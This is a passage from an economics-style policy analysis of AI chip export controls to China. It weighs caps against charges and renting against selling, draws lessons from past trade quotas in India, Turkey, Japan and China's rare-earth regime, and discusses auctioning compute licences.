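The charge caused a loss of only 10 in the earlier case where h is 0.25, but the cap does better if marginal harm also turns out 20 higher, at 40 + 0.25Q. The curves then cross at 64, exactly where officials set the cap, so the cap causes no loss. Under the charge, users still buy 84, and the last unit does harm of 61 but is worth only 36. The loss is ½ × 20 × 25 = 250. The two instruments do equally well if marginal harm rises by 7.5 when demand rises by 20, and the cap does better if marginal harm rises by more.

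Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, showed that a link between harm and demand can plausibly reverse an environmental policy recommendation from a charge to a cap. He thought the opposite reversal less likely. For compute, the link could favor either one. A surge in demand for consumer chatbots might use up chips that a developer would otherwise use for more dangerous work, and then a charge would do better. Military preparations or a breakthrough in AI agents would raise demand and danger together, which favors a cap. Those are the cases that worry officials most.

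### Chips accumulate

Harm may depend on all the chips a rival owns, including those it bought in earlier years. Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, later published in 2003, adapted Weitzman's formula to pollutants that build up over time. The advantage of a charge becomes

σ²(v − hΩ) / (2v²)

where h is now the slope of the annual marginal harm from the stock. The multiplier Ω exists because an excess sold this year goes on doing harm in later ones. If the slope of harm stays constant and demand shocks are unrelated from year to year,

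Ω = (1 + r) / ((1 + r) − (1 − d)²)

where r is the discount rate and d is the share of the stock that wears out each year. If a fifth of chips wear out annually and the discount rate is 5%, Ω is 1.05 / (1.05 − 0.64), or about 2.6. Demand shocks that persist make it larger, because one year's excess adds to the last. With a correlation of 0.5 between one year's shock and the next, Ω rises to about 6. A cap is then better whenever marginal harm is more than a sixth as steep as demand, which includes the case where h is 0.25.

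Newell and Pizer found that charges were much better than quotas for greenhouse gases. The stock in the atmosphere is so large that one year's emissions hardly change it, so each extra ton emitted that year does almost the same harm. They expected charges to be better for other accumulating pollutants too when the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%. The exceptions were pollutants whose stock is less than twenty times the annual flow, and cases where benefits and costs grow at very different rates.

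Compute falls well within the first exception. According to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the chips added during the year have 1.6 times the capacity of all those in place at the start. Because a surge in sales can greatly increase the stock within a year, the usual economic argument for taxing carbon gives little support for a charge on chips.

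### Combining a cap with prices

A government can combine instruments. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes a scheme in which the authorities issue a fixed number of tradable licences, charge a fee to anyone who exceeds their licences, and pay a subsidy for unused licences. The fee caps the licence price, and the subsidy sets a floor under it.

When h is 4, the government could issue 16 licences, sell more at 100 and buy back unused ones at 68. If demand is 20 higher than expected, users buy extra licences until 120 − Q = 100, so the total is 20. If demand is 20 lower, they sell licences back until 80 − Q = 68, so the total is 12. Each total is the best quantity for that level of demand, so the loss is zero. A plain cap would lose 40 in either case, while a plain charge would lose 640 if demand is higher and 360 if it is lower.

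The result is perfect only because the example has two possible shocks and officials know the size of each. With many possible shocks, the scheme approximates the harm curve in steps, and more price levels make the steps finer. If harm jumps at some threshold, the government would need a second, absolute limit on the extra licences, because a rival willing to pay 100 a chip could buy its way past it. The H200 arrangement combines a cap with a 25% charge but, unlike this scheme, does not release more chips when the price rises or withdraw any when it falls.

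Officials could also tie the cap to something they can observe, as the H200 rule does by allowing China half as many chips as American customers have bought. Emissions caps that rise with national income are a close parallel in climate policy. Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed regulation*, found that such caps beat fixed ones in some countries but not in others. According to *Second-best instruments for near-term climate policy*, an indexed target would beat a cap with a price ceiling only if the link between income and emissions were unrealistically close. An index is only useful if it moves with what should change the cap. American purchases of an old chip do not track demand or danger in China. If the aim is to keep a lead, though, harm depends partly on total American compute.

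Officials could also revise the cap regularly and let companies save or trade licences between years. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, by Pizer and Prest, shows that companies then price today's licences according to the limits they expect later. If the government always updates the cap to maximise net benefits, this pricing lets it reach the best outcome in every period, which it cannot do with a charge that stays fixed between revisions. US chip policy has not been that predictable, with its charge set by bargaining.

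### Why fixed caps and fees go stale

Demand can rise or fall unexpectedly, but the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen steadily. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), a summary of work at Epoch AI, tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

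Only part of this fall weakens a limit on chips, because some of it comes from cheaper computing, which doesn't change what a fixed number of chips can do. Roodman and Bye estimate that the overall decline was six times as fast as the decline in the price of compute. If they are comparing rates on a logarithmic scale, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and the remaining factor of 8.5 came from better models, better software and lower profit margins. The 8.5 is an upper estimate of how much more work each chip can do at a fixed level of difficulty, because it includes lower margins, which do not make chips more productive.

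At that rate, a cap of 60,000 chips a year would allow as much work after one year as 510,000 chips did before. A fee of $5,000 a chip would amount to about $590 for the work one chip did before. The fee could become outdated faster than the cap, because buyers who get more from each chip may also want more chips, and a fee lets them buy more. Global computing capacity grew while AI became cheaper, which suggests that the savings have not reduced demand for chips.

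Whether this makes a policy too loose depends on its aim. If officials fear a fixed capability, such as help with making a weapon, a cap that was safe last year may be too loose now. If they want to stay ahead of a rival, the rival's progress matters less as long as the leader gains as much from each chip. A fixed cap could then become stricter over time, as the H200 cap does.

Officials cannot lower a cap by a standard percentage each year, because the price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls at widely varying rates. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices fall fastest for new achievements, at about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years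 later. The price of a dangerous capability would therefore fall fastest just after a leading model first acquired it, when officials had had the least time to respond.

Heim and Koessler add reasons to raise a threshold over time as well as to lower it. Experience may show that models above it are less dangerous than people feared, and society may get better at resisting attacks. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers also cross a fixed threshold, which makes the rule more burdensome.

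Revising the limit on new sales does not affect chips already sold. At the same rate of improvement, a country with 50,000 chips could do as much with them next year as it could with 425,000 today. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. If a capability needs only one such card, a cap on data-centre chips can only delay access to it.

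### Renting keeps an option that selling gives up

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposes renting chips to Chinese customers over the cloud instead of selling them, because a seller cannot take chips back. American companies would keep the chips and could cut off access if a threat arose. They could also renegotiate at each renewal, whereas buyers replace chips only every three or four years. The article adds that chip designers would still earn money from selling to American cloud companies, which would earn more by renting the chips out.

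The advantage is clearest when officials expect to learn more about the harm. Suppose a chip lasts five years and brings the exporting country $6,000 a year, whether it sells the chip or rents it out. The chip has a 70% chance of doing $2,000 of harm a year and a 30% chance of doing $20,000. Officials find out which after the first year.

Expected harm is 0.7 × $2,000 + 0.3 × $20,000 = $7,400 a year, which exceeds the benefit by $1,400. Over five years a sale would lose $7,000, so the government should refuse it. Under a rental it loses $1,400 in the first year and then continues only if harm is low, gaining $4,000 a year for four years:

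−$1,400 + 0.7 × 4 × $4,000 = $9,800

The right to stop is worth the difference, $16,800 a chip. This value is largest when officials are very unsure about harm and expect to learn quickly, which fairly describes their position on AI. Renting also makes caps and fees easier to update, because officials can change the limit on hours or the charge per hour without recovering any hardware.

But this works only if officials learn about the harm in time, they can end the rental, and ending it stops the harm. Each of these conditions is doubtful in practice.

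Cloud companies could let officials see what customers do with compute, which nobody can see after a sale. Tan notes that these companies have the technical means to monitor customers' work but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. US intelligence agencies can also collect information on foreign users from American cloud companies. A determined customer can make monitoring harder by splitting a training run among several data centres or renting through shell companies. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can watch them more easily in the United States, so the rentals that are easiest to monitor may attract the fewest customers.

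Existing contracts are also less flexible than RAND's proposal suggests. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, so those contracts come up for renewal less often than a buyer would replace its chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had little authority over rentals from data centres inside the United States, where a cut-off would be easiest to carry out. The House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau this authority. A government that wants to be able to cut off rentals needs short contracts, or a legal right to suspend long ones, before the chips go into service.

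A customer that spent the first year training a dangerous model can download the weights and run them elsewhere after its access ends. In the example, if the $20,000 of annual harm continued after a cut-off, the option to end access would be worthless. Renting gives more control over uses that need a steady supply of computing, such as serving millions of users or running large numbers of agents. It also keeps hardware away from uses that need chips on the spot, such as Tan's examples of autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions.

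People disagree about how much leverage the United States gains by renting out compute. Just Security published an argument that rented compute and American AI services offer more lasting influence than chip sales, because Chinese engineers are learning to make software run on any company's chips. Tan reports the opposing view that a cut-off is a lever the United States "can pull only once". After that, Chinese firms would rely on domestic chips, and Beijing might retaliate by restricting rare earths. On this view, carrying out the threat ends its value, so officials have a reason to delay a cut-off even after they learn that the harm is high.

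Renting could also supply far more compute than officials intend. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. The Japanese cloud deal that Tencent signed in December 2025 gave it access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are more powerful than the H200s it could apply to buy. A rented chip is safer than the same chip sold because access can be cut off, but a government can easily lose that advantage by renting out several times as many chips, or much better ones. A rental scheme therefore still needs a cap on computing power, both per customer and in total.

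## What did import licences and export quotas do in other markets?

The American caps on AI chips are less than two years old, and Beijing's own limit has hidden most of their effects. Older trade restrictions have a longer record. India and Turkey licensed imports in the 1960s, Japan limited its exports of cars and then of memory chips in the 1980s, and China capped exports of rare earths until 2015. Economists have estimated who gained from these limits and examined how buyers and sellers got around them.

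### Import licences in India and Turkey

Krueger argued that firms waste resources competing for licences. This matters most if the licences are worth a lot, so she estimated their value. Her figures for India in 1964 cover several kinds of government control.

| Source of rent | Million rupees |
|---|---|
| Import licences | 10,271 |
| Steel, cement, cars and other controlled goods | 3,000 |
| Railways | 602 |
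| Rationed bank credit | 407 |
| Public investment | 365 |
| Total | 14,645 |

Krueger estimated that rents from government controls totalled 7.3% of India's national income, with import licences making up 5.1%. The import figure is a cautious guess, because she assumed that licences were worth 75% of the value of imports, while an Indian government committee on corruption had reported that they were worth 100% to 500% of their face value. At 100%, import licences would have been worth 6.8% of national income. She left out investment permits because she had no sound basis for valuing them.

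For Turkey in 1968 she had actual prices, for a sample of about a tenth of all imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival. Duties, taxes and landing charges raised that to 1,443 million, and wholesale prices came to 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a 50% mark-up for their normal costs and counted the rest as rent:

3,568 − 1.5 × 1,443 ≈ 1,404 million lira

The rent was about 2.6 times what the goods had cost on arrival. Imports were 6% of national income, so she estimated that import licence rents were about 15% of Turkey's gross national product. The estimate depends heavily on the mark-up wholesalers needed. With a 100% mark-up, the rents would have been about 7.5% of gross national product.

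Turkish importers earned this money even after paying duties and other charges worth 164% of the arrival price. A high charge still leaves importers a large rent if a quota keeps goods much scarcer than the charge alone would. The H200 was in a similar position in 2026, when a Chinese limit was much more restrictive than the 25% American duty.

India allotted import licences for materials and parts by factory capacity, so a firm with idle machines could still profit by adding more. If the economy grew while imports stayed fixed, each licence became more valuable, and firms had reason to keep adding capacity without producing any more. Krueger expected the most efficient firms to build the most idle capacity, because they would earn the most from it. Where officials allotted licences case by case, some firms moved to the capital or hired officials' relatives, and most of them considered this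 part of running a business.

The figures of 7.3% and 15% are upper estimates of the waste. They describe countries that licensed a large part of their trade, whereas chip licences cover a few products from a few companies. The ways applicants competed for licences may be more relevant to chip licensing than the percentages. If companies inflated their requests for American chip licences, they behaved much as applicants did under India's and Turkey's rules.

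### Japan's limit on car exports

In 1981 members of Congress from both parties were ready to impose a quota on Japanese cars. According to City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past*, the Reagan administration instead persuaded Japan's trade ministry, MITI, to limit exports itself. *Auto Prices and Exchange Rates* (2007) puts the limits at 1.68 million cars a year at first, 1.85 million in 1984, and 2.3 million from 1985 until the end of the decade.

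Because Japan ran the export restraint, its carmakers could charge the higher price and keep the rent. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) put the welfare cost at more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984, or at least $1.7 billion a year. A university thesis, *The cost of the voluntary export restraint of Japanese automobile exports*, estimated that the restraint cost the US economy $8.4 billion between 1981 and 1984. That is roughly $1,200 to $1,700 a car, depending on whether the total covers three or four years of the limit.

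Feenstra also compared Japanese cars, which faced a quota from April 1981, with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25% tariff from August 1980. He found that the imported cars improved substantially, but found no clear change in the trucks. This is what theory predicts, since a cap on units favours better units and a percentage charge does not. Though unusually good, the comparison is imperfect because car and truck buyers want different things and nobody set the tariff to be as strict as the quota.

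Feenstra later argued that buyers valued the added features less than they had valued such features before. He estimated the resulting loss at a quarter to a third of the value of the upgrading. For a car that gained $900 worth of features, the loss would be about $225 to $300.

Upgrading would probably waste less money with AI chips than with cars, but it would do more to undermine the cap. A company training a large model can use almost any increase in speed, while someone who wants a basic car gets little from extra trim.

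The limit applied only to cars shipped from Japan. Honda began making cars in Marysville, Ohio, in 1982, and other Japanese companies also shifted production to the United States. This avoided the limit, but it brought factories to the country that had asked for protection.

### The 1986 agreement on memory chips

By the early 1980s Japanese firms dominated the market for DRAMs, the chips that temporarily store a computer's data. American makers accused them of dumping, which in this case meant selling below a "fair value" that US officials calculated from production costs. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, is sceptical of the charge. Only one Japanese firm gave officials verifiable profit figures for the first half of 1985, and it had made a profit of more than 8% on the chips in question.

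In the September 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop the low-priced sales. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win just over 20% of Japan's chip market within five years.

1. Japanese exporters reported their costs and their American sales to the US Commerce Department.
2. Each quarter the department calculated a minimum price for each company.
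3. MITI was responsible for making companies respect these prices, but had no legal power to cut their output. It published production targets, delayed export licences for firms that ignored them, and in February 1987 recommended a 10% cut in output.

The price floor had therefore become an export cap in practice. American chipmakers complained that MITI was creating artificial shortages, although MITI had no obvious other way to raise prices.

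The first price floors were based on old cost data, and by late September the American price of a common memory chip had almost doubled. Better data brought the floors down the next quarter. Chips stayed cheap in other countries, and Irwin recounts stories of traders who bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the border by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 made a trip worth more than $40,000. Irwin doesn't estimate the total amount smuggled.

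The US government wanted Japan to stop cheap sales in other countries too, but the agreement only committed Japan to monitor them. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents for the Japanese company Oki into selling chips below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators presented the invoices as evidence. The next month President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, $135 million of it because of cheap sales in other countries. Japanese firms then followed MITI's instructions more closely, and by November the administration was satisfied on this point. The pressure worked because a few large manufacturers controlled supply and their own government could influence them. The US government has similar influence over Nvidia and AMD, but much less over a trader in Southeast Asia.

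The price of the same type of chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when memory prices would normally have been falling. Irwin attributes most of the rise to booming computer sales, and says the production cuts added to it. He cites market analysts who estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on the next generation of DRAMs in 1988. American prices stayed well above the official floors even after MITI relaxed its controls in 1989, which suggests that the controls had helped Japanese companies to coordinate. Prices did not rise in the same way for EPROMs, another kind of memory chip under the same price rules, because American producers had never left that market.

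Irwin reports an estimate that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million. In the same estimate, the agreement accounted for about 2,300 American chip jobs, so buyers lost about $520,000 per job. According to another rough calculation, each job saved in memory chips eliminated one in computer manufacturing.

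Micron, one of the last American firms still making DRAMs, increased its sales sixfold between 1986 and 1988, but the agreement did not bring back the firms that had left. A joint venture to restart production collapsed in 1990 when too few buyers would commit to it. Higher prices instead sped up the entry of South Korean companies, including Samsung, which later became the world's largest DRAM maker.

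Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the agreement's price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor was set without allowing for the fall in chipmakers' costs as they gain experience. It also guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, about 90% of them Japanese. Because the floor did not apply inside Japan, Japanese computer makers could buy memory for less than their foreign rivals. A cap on AI chip exports could give American developers a similar advantage over Chinese ones, though this would be part of the cap's purpose.

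The price rules lasted less than five years. In 1988 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, ruled against Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a group to lobby for computer makers. A new agreement in 1991 dropped the price floors. The foreign share of Japan's market passed 20% at the end of 1992.

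The 1986 policy applied to the same industry, but the importing country wanted higher prices at home to save its own producers. With AI chips, the exporting country is trying to keep a product from a rival, and its producers would like to sell more.

### China's rare-earth quotas

Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of 17 metals, in magnets, catalysts, lighting and electronics, often in tiny amounts. In 2009 China mined 98% of the world's supply (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, 2025). China had limited exports by quota since 1999. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and in September, during a dispute over a fishing boat, reports spread that it had halted shipments to Japan. World prices of individual metals rose by factors of 10 to 45.

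Chinese manufacturers paid much less for rare earths than foreign ones did. Figures from Lynas, an Australian mining company, showed some rare earths selling abroad for more than twice their price in China, according to a Reuters report reposted by the Southern Mongolian Human Rights Information Center. China also taxed exports, so part of the price gap went to its treasury. BOFIT (2015), a research institute of Finland's central bank, says the quotas and taxes protected China's own processing industry.

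The price gap rewarded smugglers, but nobody knows exactly how much they moved. *Situation and Policies of China's Rare Earth Industry* (2012), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, reports that foreign customs recorded 35% more rare earths arriving from China than Chinese customs recorded leaving in 2006, 59% more in 2007 and 36% more in 2008. Smuggling was therefore already common before the 2010 cut.

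The English text says that the foreign customs figure for 2011 was "1.2-fold over" the Chinese one, which could mean either 1.2 times as much or 120% more. Legal exports that year were about 18,600 tonnes, so smugglers moved about 3,700 tonnes on the first reading and about 22,300 on the second. China Daily's *Smuggling blights rare earths industry* used the second reading and reported that smuggled exports exceeded legal ones by 20%. Later industry estimates make that plausible. China Economic Review's *Rare earths still plentiful despite crackdown on smuggling operations* cites a figure of 40,000 tons smuggled in the year before the quotas ended, against 28,000 tons of official exports.

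By then companies were not using the whole quota. Legal exports in the first half of 2012 were 4,908 tonnes, according to *China's rare earth exports plunge by over 40%*, while the quota for the full year was 31,130 tonnes. A company with unused quota has no need to smuggle to get round it, but may still smuggle to avoid the export duty. A senior customs official named the duty, along with foreign demand, as a main cause of smuggling. Illegal mines also needed a way to sell their output. An analyst quoted in Shanghai Metals Market's *Market Interpretation of Removal of China Rare Earth Export Quotas* (2015) blamed smuggling for the unused quotas. This could also be true, since each smuggled tonne replaced a legal sale. Either way, the duty and the limits on mining probably encouraged more smuggling in these years than the quota did.

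In March 2012 the United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's export duties and quotas on rare earths. China defended the duties as environmental protection and the quotas as conservation of a limited resource. Its 20% cut to the domestic production quota in 2010 gave some support to the second claim. But a WTO panel found that the export quotas served industrial policy, and China lost its appeal in August 2014. *China eases controls on rare earths after WTO complaint* (2015) reported that China scrapped the quotas in January 2015 but kept export licences. Later that year China replaced the export duty with a tax on the resource itself.

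Prices had fallen long before the ruling. *Just when you thought rare earth prices couldn't fall any further* reports that the average export price dropped 47.8% in 2014, the third year of steep declines. New mines were only a small part of the reason. A Lynas processing plant that Malaysia approved in 2007 did not start production until 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and restarted in 2018. *China Ends Rare-Earth Minerals Export Quotas* (Yap, 2015) put China's share of world output at 86%, down from 93%.

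Alfaro and colleagues found a faster response among the companies that used rare earths. Patents on ways to use less of them or replace them rose sharply outside China after 2010. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with 2002 to 2009, which adds up to about 3% over eight years. Exposed industries in China, where supplies were still plentiful, had no similar gain.

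This compares industries, so it does not prove that the quotas made any importing country richer. In the economists' model, new technology offset almost all of the loss to other countries, and China made a modest gain. China's gain was large when the model held technology fixed. The quotas also did not end China's dominance of the market. China still processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it restricted exports of seven of them and of rare-earth magnets in response to American tariffs.

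This result depends mainly on buyers having no close substitute for the restricted good, and AI developers have none for chips. A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips has good reason to look for training methods that need fewer, and can keep using those methods after the restrictions end. The size of the effect could be quite different, because rare earths are a tiny part of most products that contain them, whereas compute is one of the main costs of a large AI model.

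### How a security cap differs from an industrial one

People got round these restrictions at different speeds. Traders were moving memory chips across borders within months. Car and electronics companies announced work on products with fewer rare earths in 2010, the year of the cut, but new mines and processing plants took years. A government that wants to weaken foreign producers permanently may be disappointed when new ones eventually appear. If it only needs to keep a lead in AI for a few years, rival chipmaking may grow slowly enough to allow that, and smuggling and more efficient software are more urgent problems.

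Small leaks also matter more when a quota protects security than when it protects an industry. If Japanese car shipments to the United States had exceeded the limit by 5%, the extra 84,000 cars would hardly have affected Detroit's carmakers. An extra 5% on the estimated H200 ceiling is 42,500 chips, more than four times the 10,000 slower chips that could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 39 days. The harm also depends on who gets the chips, since a few thousand in a military laboratory could matter more than many times that number serving a shopping app.

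The United States benefited when car production moved there, because Honda's factory employed Americans. But when Chinese developers move their training to data centres in Southeast Asia, they keep the computing power that the cap was supposed to deny them.

Who earns the rent can also affect security. Irwin notes that Japanese chipmakers could put their windfall into research and new factories. Nvidia can do the same in the United States if it earns the rent from an export cap, but if the rent goes to licensed Chinese buyers or resellers, it can help build up the industry that Washington is trying to hold back.

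An export cap on AI chips also faces different political opposition than the 1986 price floors on memory chips did. American computer makers had to pay the higher prices, and they organised to remove the floors. Most of the buyers who lose from an export cap are abroad, and American developers may gain because more chips stay at home. The strongest domestic opponents are the sellers. A cap imposed for security reasons could therefore outlast the price floors even if it works badly, because its mistakes harm fewer American voters and companies.

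Governments can defend such a cap under a separate GATT exception for essential security interests, so the rare-earth ruling does not settle its legality. But the dispute also raised doubts about China's motives, because China said it was conserving a scarce resource while its own manufacturers bought the metals more cheaply than foreigners could. A government that limits chip exports because it considers powerful models dangerous will have similar trouble explaining why only foreigners face a limit if its own developers can buy as many chips as they like.

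## Could compute licences be auctioned?

Turkish importers, Japanese carmakers and Japanese memory producers all kept quota rents that a government could have collected by selling the licences. For ten years, New Zealand did sell its import licences, and it raised money from most of them. Licences for frontier chips would be harder to auction because so few firms make the chips and the highest bidder may be someone who should not have them.

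### The case for an auction

In the earlier example, with many competing sellers and a cap of 300,000 chips, a licence is worth $25,000. Bidders would compete until they were paying about that much, and the treasury would collect the whole $7.5 billion. Firms would have little reason to lobby for a larger allotment, since they could buy more licences, but they would still lobby over the size of the cap and who may bid.

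The auction price also gives officials useful information. A company can easily exaggerate its needs when it only has to request licences, but bidders who have to pay are more careful. The price of a licence shows what one more chip is worth to buyers beyond what they pay the seller. If sellers compete, officials can compare that figure directly with the harm from one more chip. They could also see from a sudden jump in price between auctions that demand had changed.

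Skully's *Economics of Tariff-Rate Quota Administration*, written for the US Department of Agriculture, judged seven ways of allotting import quotas by whether they discriminate between suppliers, and concluded that auctions were best. A government that rations chips for security reasons wants to discriminate between buyers, so this argument for auctions applies only among buyers it considers equally safe.

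### New Zealand's ten years of tenders

New Zealand auctioned import licences by tender from 1981 to 1991 as a step towards replacing its quotas with tariffs. In 1982 the minister in charge, Hugh Templeton, rejected a proposal to allot licences by ballot. He said tenders sent the scarcity value to the government "rather than into the hands of importers" (Press, *Import ballots rejected*, 1982).

New Zealand's import licence auctions covered more than 400 categories of goods, including underwater spear guns and meat offal. *Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) describes the procedure. Most licences came in units that each allowed NZ$2,000 of imports. Any resident firm or person could submit a sealed bid. The highest bids won until the units ran out, and each winner owed what it had bid. Many winners failed to pay. In 1986 the government began to demand security deposits,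 and the defaults stopped.

Bids for car import licences in the first round of 1985 outnumbered the licences eight to one, according to *Another chance to bid to import vehicles*. The New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licence Tender Results* lists winners from an October 1987 round of 17,870 units, enough for about $36 million of cars. The top bids were around $1,000 a unit, or half the value of the imports. BMW took 1,000 units at $741. R P M Trading won identical licences at nine different prices between $758 and $841, although bids of $700 also won. On its most expensive licences, it paid at least $141 a unit more than it needed to. A uniform-price auction, in which every winner pays the lowest winning bid, would have spared the firm from having to guess how low it could bid and still win.

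In the auctions from 1987 to 1990 that McAfee and colleagues studied, winning bids averaged 17.5% of the value of the imports. Holders could resell their licences, and one Auckland broker recorded 1,447 such sales, on average about 200 days after the auction. Resale prices, adjusted for interest, averaged 33% of import value, while the winning bids for those licences had averaged about 26%. The government therefore captured a good deal of the rent, but roughly a fifth of the resale value of those licences went to someone other than the treasury.

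It is hard to explain why the gap lasted, since anyone who noticed it could have entered the next auction. Fear of overpaying can lower bids, but in a simple model it produces a gap of more than 20% only with three or fewer bidders, and these auctions usually had dozens. McAfee and colleagues tentatively blame brokers who bought licences on speculation and charged high prices when demand rose. The resale data come from one broker that dealt mainly in clothing, so the gap may have been smaller for other goods.

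The government never used the bids to set tariffs, as it had planned, but it usually abolished the quotas with the lowest bids first. This gave local manufacturers a reason to bid high and keep their protection. A chip auction would create a similar temptation. Huawei could buy licences through an affiliate and leave them unused to keep American chips out of the market. Cancelling licences that nobody uses within a few months would make this less effective.

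Australia sold quota for textiles, clothing and footwear in the same years. The Government Gazette's *Allocation of Quota by Tender for the 1982 Quota Period* covers at least 23 categories. By 1990 the customs service was combining tenders with ballots and a "base" quota, according to the Government Gazette's *Australian Customs Service Tariff Quotas*. A government could auction only part of its chip licences, say a tenth, to learn the price, and then allot the rest by review.

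### What would American quotas have raised?

In 1987 C. Fred Bergsten, Wendy Takacs and two co-authors published a book on auctioning American import quotas, and supporters of the idea thought the administrative problems were manageable. Congress asked its budget office how much auctions could raise. *Revenue Estimate for Auctioning Existing Import Quotas* (Parker, 1987) estimated $3.7 billion for that year, including $2.2 billion from clothing. Sugar, for example, cost up to 15 cents a pound more in the United States than on the world market, so licences for the quota of about 2 billion pounds were worth about $0.3 billion.

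Two years later, the budget office's *Economic Assessment of Auctioning Existing Import Quotas* (Schwartz, 1989) gave a lower estimate of at most $2.6 billion for 1990. Licences can lose their value quickly. Parker had expected steel licences to be worth $0.9 billion in 1989, but Schwartz expected them to be worth nothing in 1990, because the dollar had fallen, American mills had become more productive, and the main foreign suppliers no longer seemed likely to fill their quotas.

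An auction of H200 licences in 2026 would have had the same problem. If Beijing admits 200,000 chips and Washington offers 850,000 licences, most of the licences are useless and their price falls towards zero.

Both estimates also assume perfect competition. If that assumption fails, Schwartz warned, the revenue "could be much less".

### How a single seller can make the revenue vanish

Krishna showed that an auction can raise nothing when the seller is a monopolist. In the earlier example, buyers will pay up to $35,000 each for 300,000 chips, including the licence, so a licence is worth $35,000 minus the price of the chip. If bidders expect the monopolist to keep its old price of $30,000, they will offer $5,000 a licence and the treasury will collect $1.5 billion. But the monopolist can raise its price to $35,000 without losing sales, because the cap already holds them at 300,000. Bidders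 who expect this will offer nothing, and the seller will make the same $7.5 billion profit as if the government had given the licences away.

This happens whenever the seller can set a separate price for the capped market. American export rules help the seller do this, because customers elsewhere cannot legally resell restricted chips to China.

Krishna found that making the monopolist charge everyone the same price protects the government's revenue only if the cap is well below what buyers would otherwise import. Suppose American and Chinese buyers have the same demand curve, and the monopolist must set one price for both.

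| Cap on sales to China | Price to everyone | Value of a licence | Auction revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | – | – |
| 300,000 | $35,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | $32,500 | $12,500 | $1.25bn |

With a cap of 300,000, the seller would earn $14 billion by keeping the price at $30,000 and $15 billion by raising it to $35,000 everywhere, so it raises the price. The licences are still worthless, and American buyers now pay $5,000 more per chip. With a cap of 100,000, the seller would have to charge $45,000 to capture the full value of a licence, and it would lose too many American sales at that price.

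Krishna, in *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas*, suggests giving the seller part of the auction revenue, so that it gains less from raising its price. If the government gives the seller half the revenue in the 300,000 case, the seller charges $33,750 and a licence sells for $1,250. The treasury keeps about $190 million, and the seller does slightly better than before. But if the seller can charge China a separate price, no share below 100% changes its behaviour.

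A reserve price, which is the lowest bid the government will accept, is simpler. With a reserve of $10,000, the monopolist has to price its chips low enough that buyers will still pay the reserve. It charges $25,000, still sells 300,000 chips, and the treasury gets $3 billion. A $10,000 fee would have the same effect. If officials set the reserve at $15,000, the seller chooses to sell only 250,000 chips. So with one seller, an auction raises only what the reserve price brings in, and setting the reserve amounts to setting a fee.

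### Is Nvidia that seller?

Nvidia has rivals, but Krishna found that even with a few competing sellers, an auction raises nothing unless the cap is quite restrictive. Competition from AMD would do most to raise revenue if the same licence covered either company's chips. If AMD offered an equivalent chip for $20,000, Nvidia would have to match that price, and a licence would be worth $15,000. But the H200 rule caps each product separately, so an H200 licence could be used only to buy from Nvidia. Pooling the caps would be an easy improvement, but AMD would also need enough chips to be a real alternative, and factory space was scarce in 2026.

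A Huawei chip needs no American licence, so if it did the same work for $13,000, nobody would pay more than $13,000 for an American chip and its licence together. Competition from Huawei therefore shrinks the rent, whereas AMD's moves it from Nvidia to the treasury. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so their chips would matter mostly in an auction that also covered rented compute.

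The Chinese market of 2026 suggests that Nvidia doesn't take the whole rent even when it could. Middlemen could profit from scarce H200s only if someone earlier in the supply chain had sold the chips for less than the final buyer would pay. A company that hopes to deal with the same customers for years may not want to charge them the most it can. An auction might therefore bring in more than Krishna's result implies, at least until Nvidia saw what buyers were paying for licences and knew how far to raise its price.

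### Who should bid?

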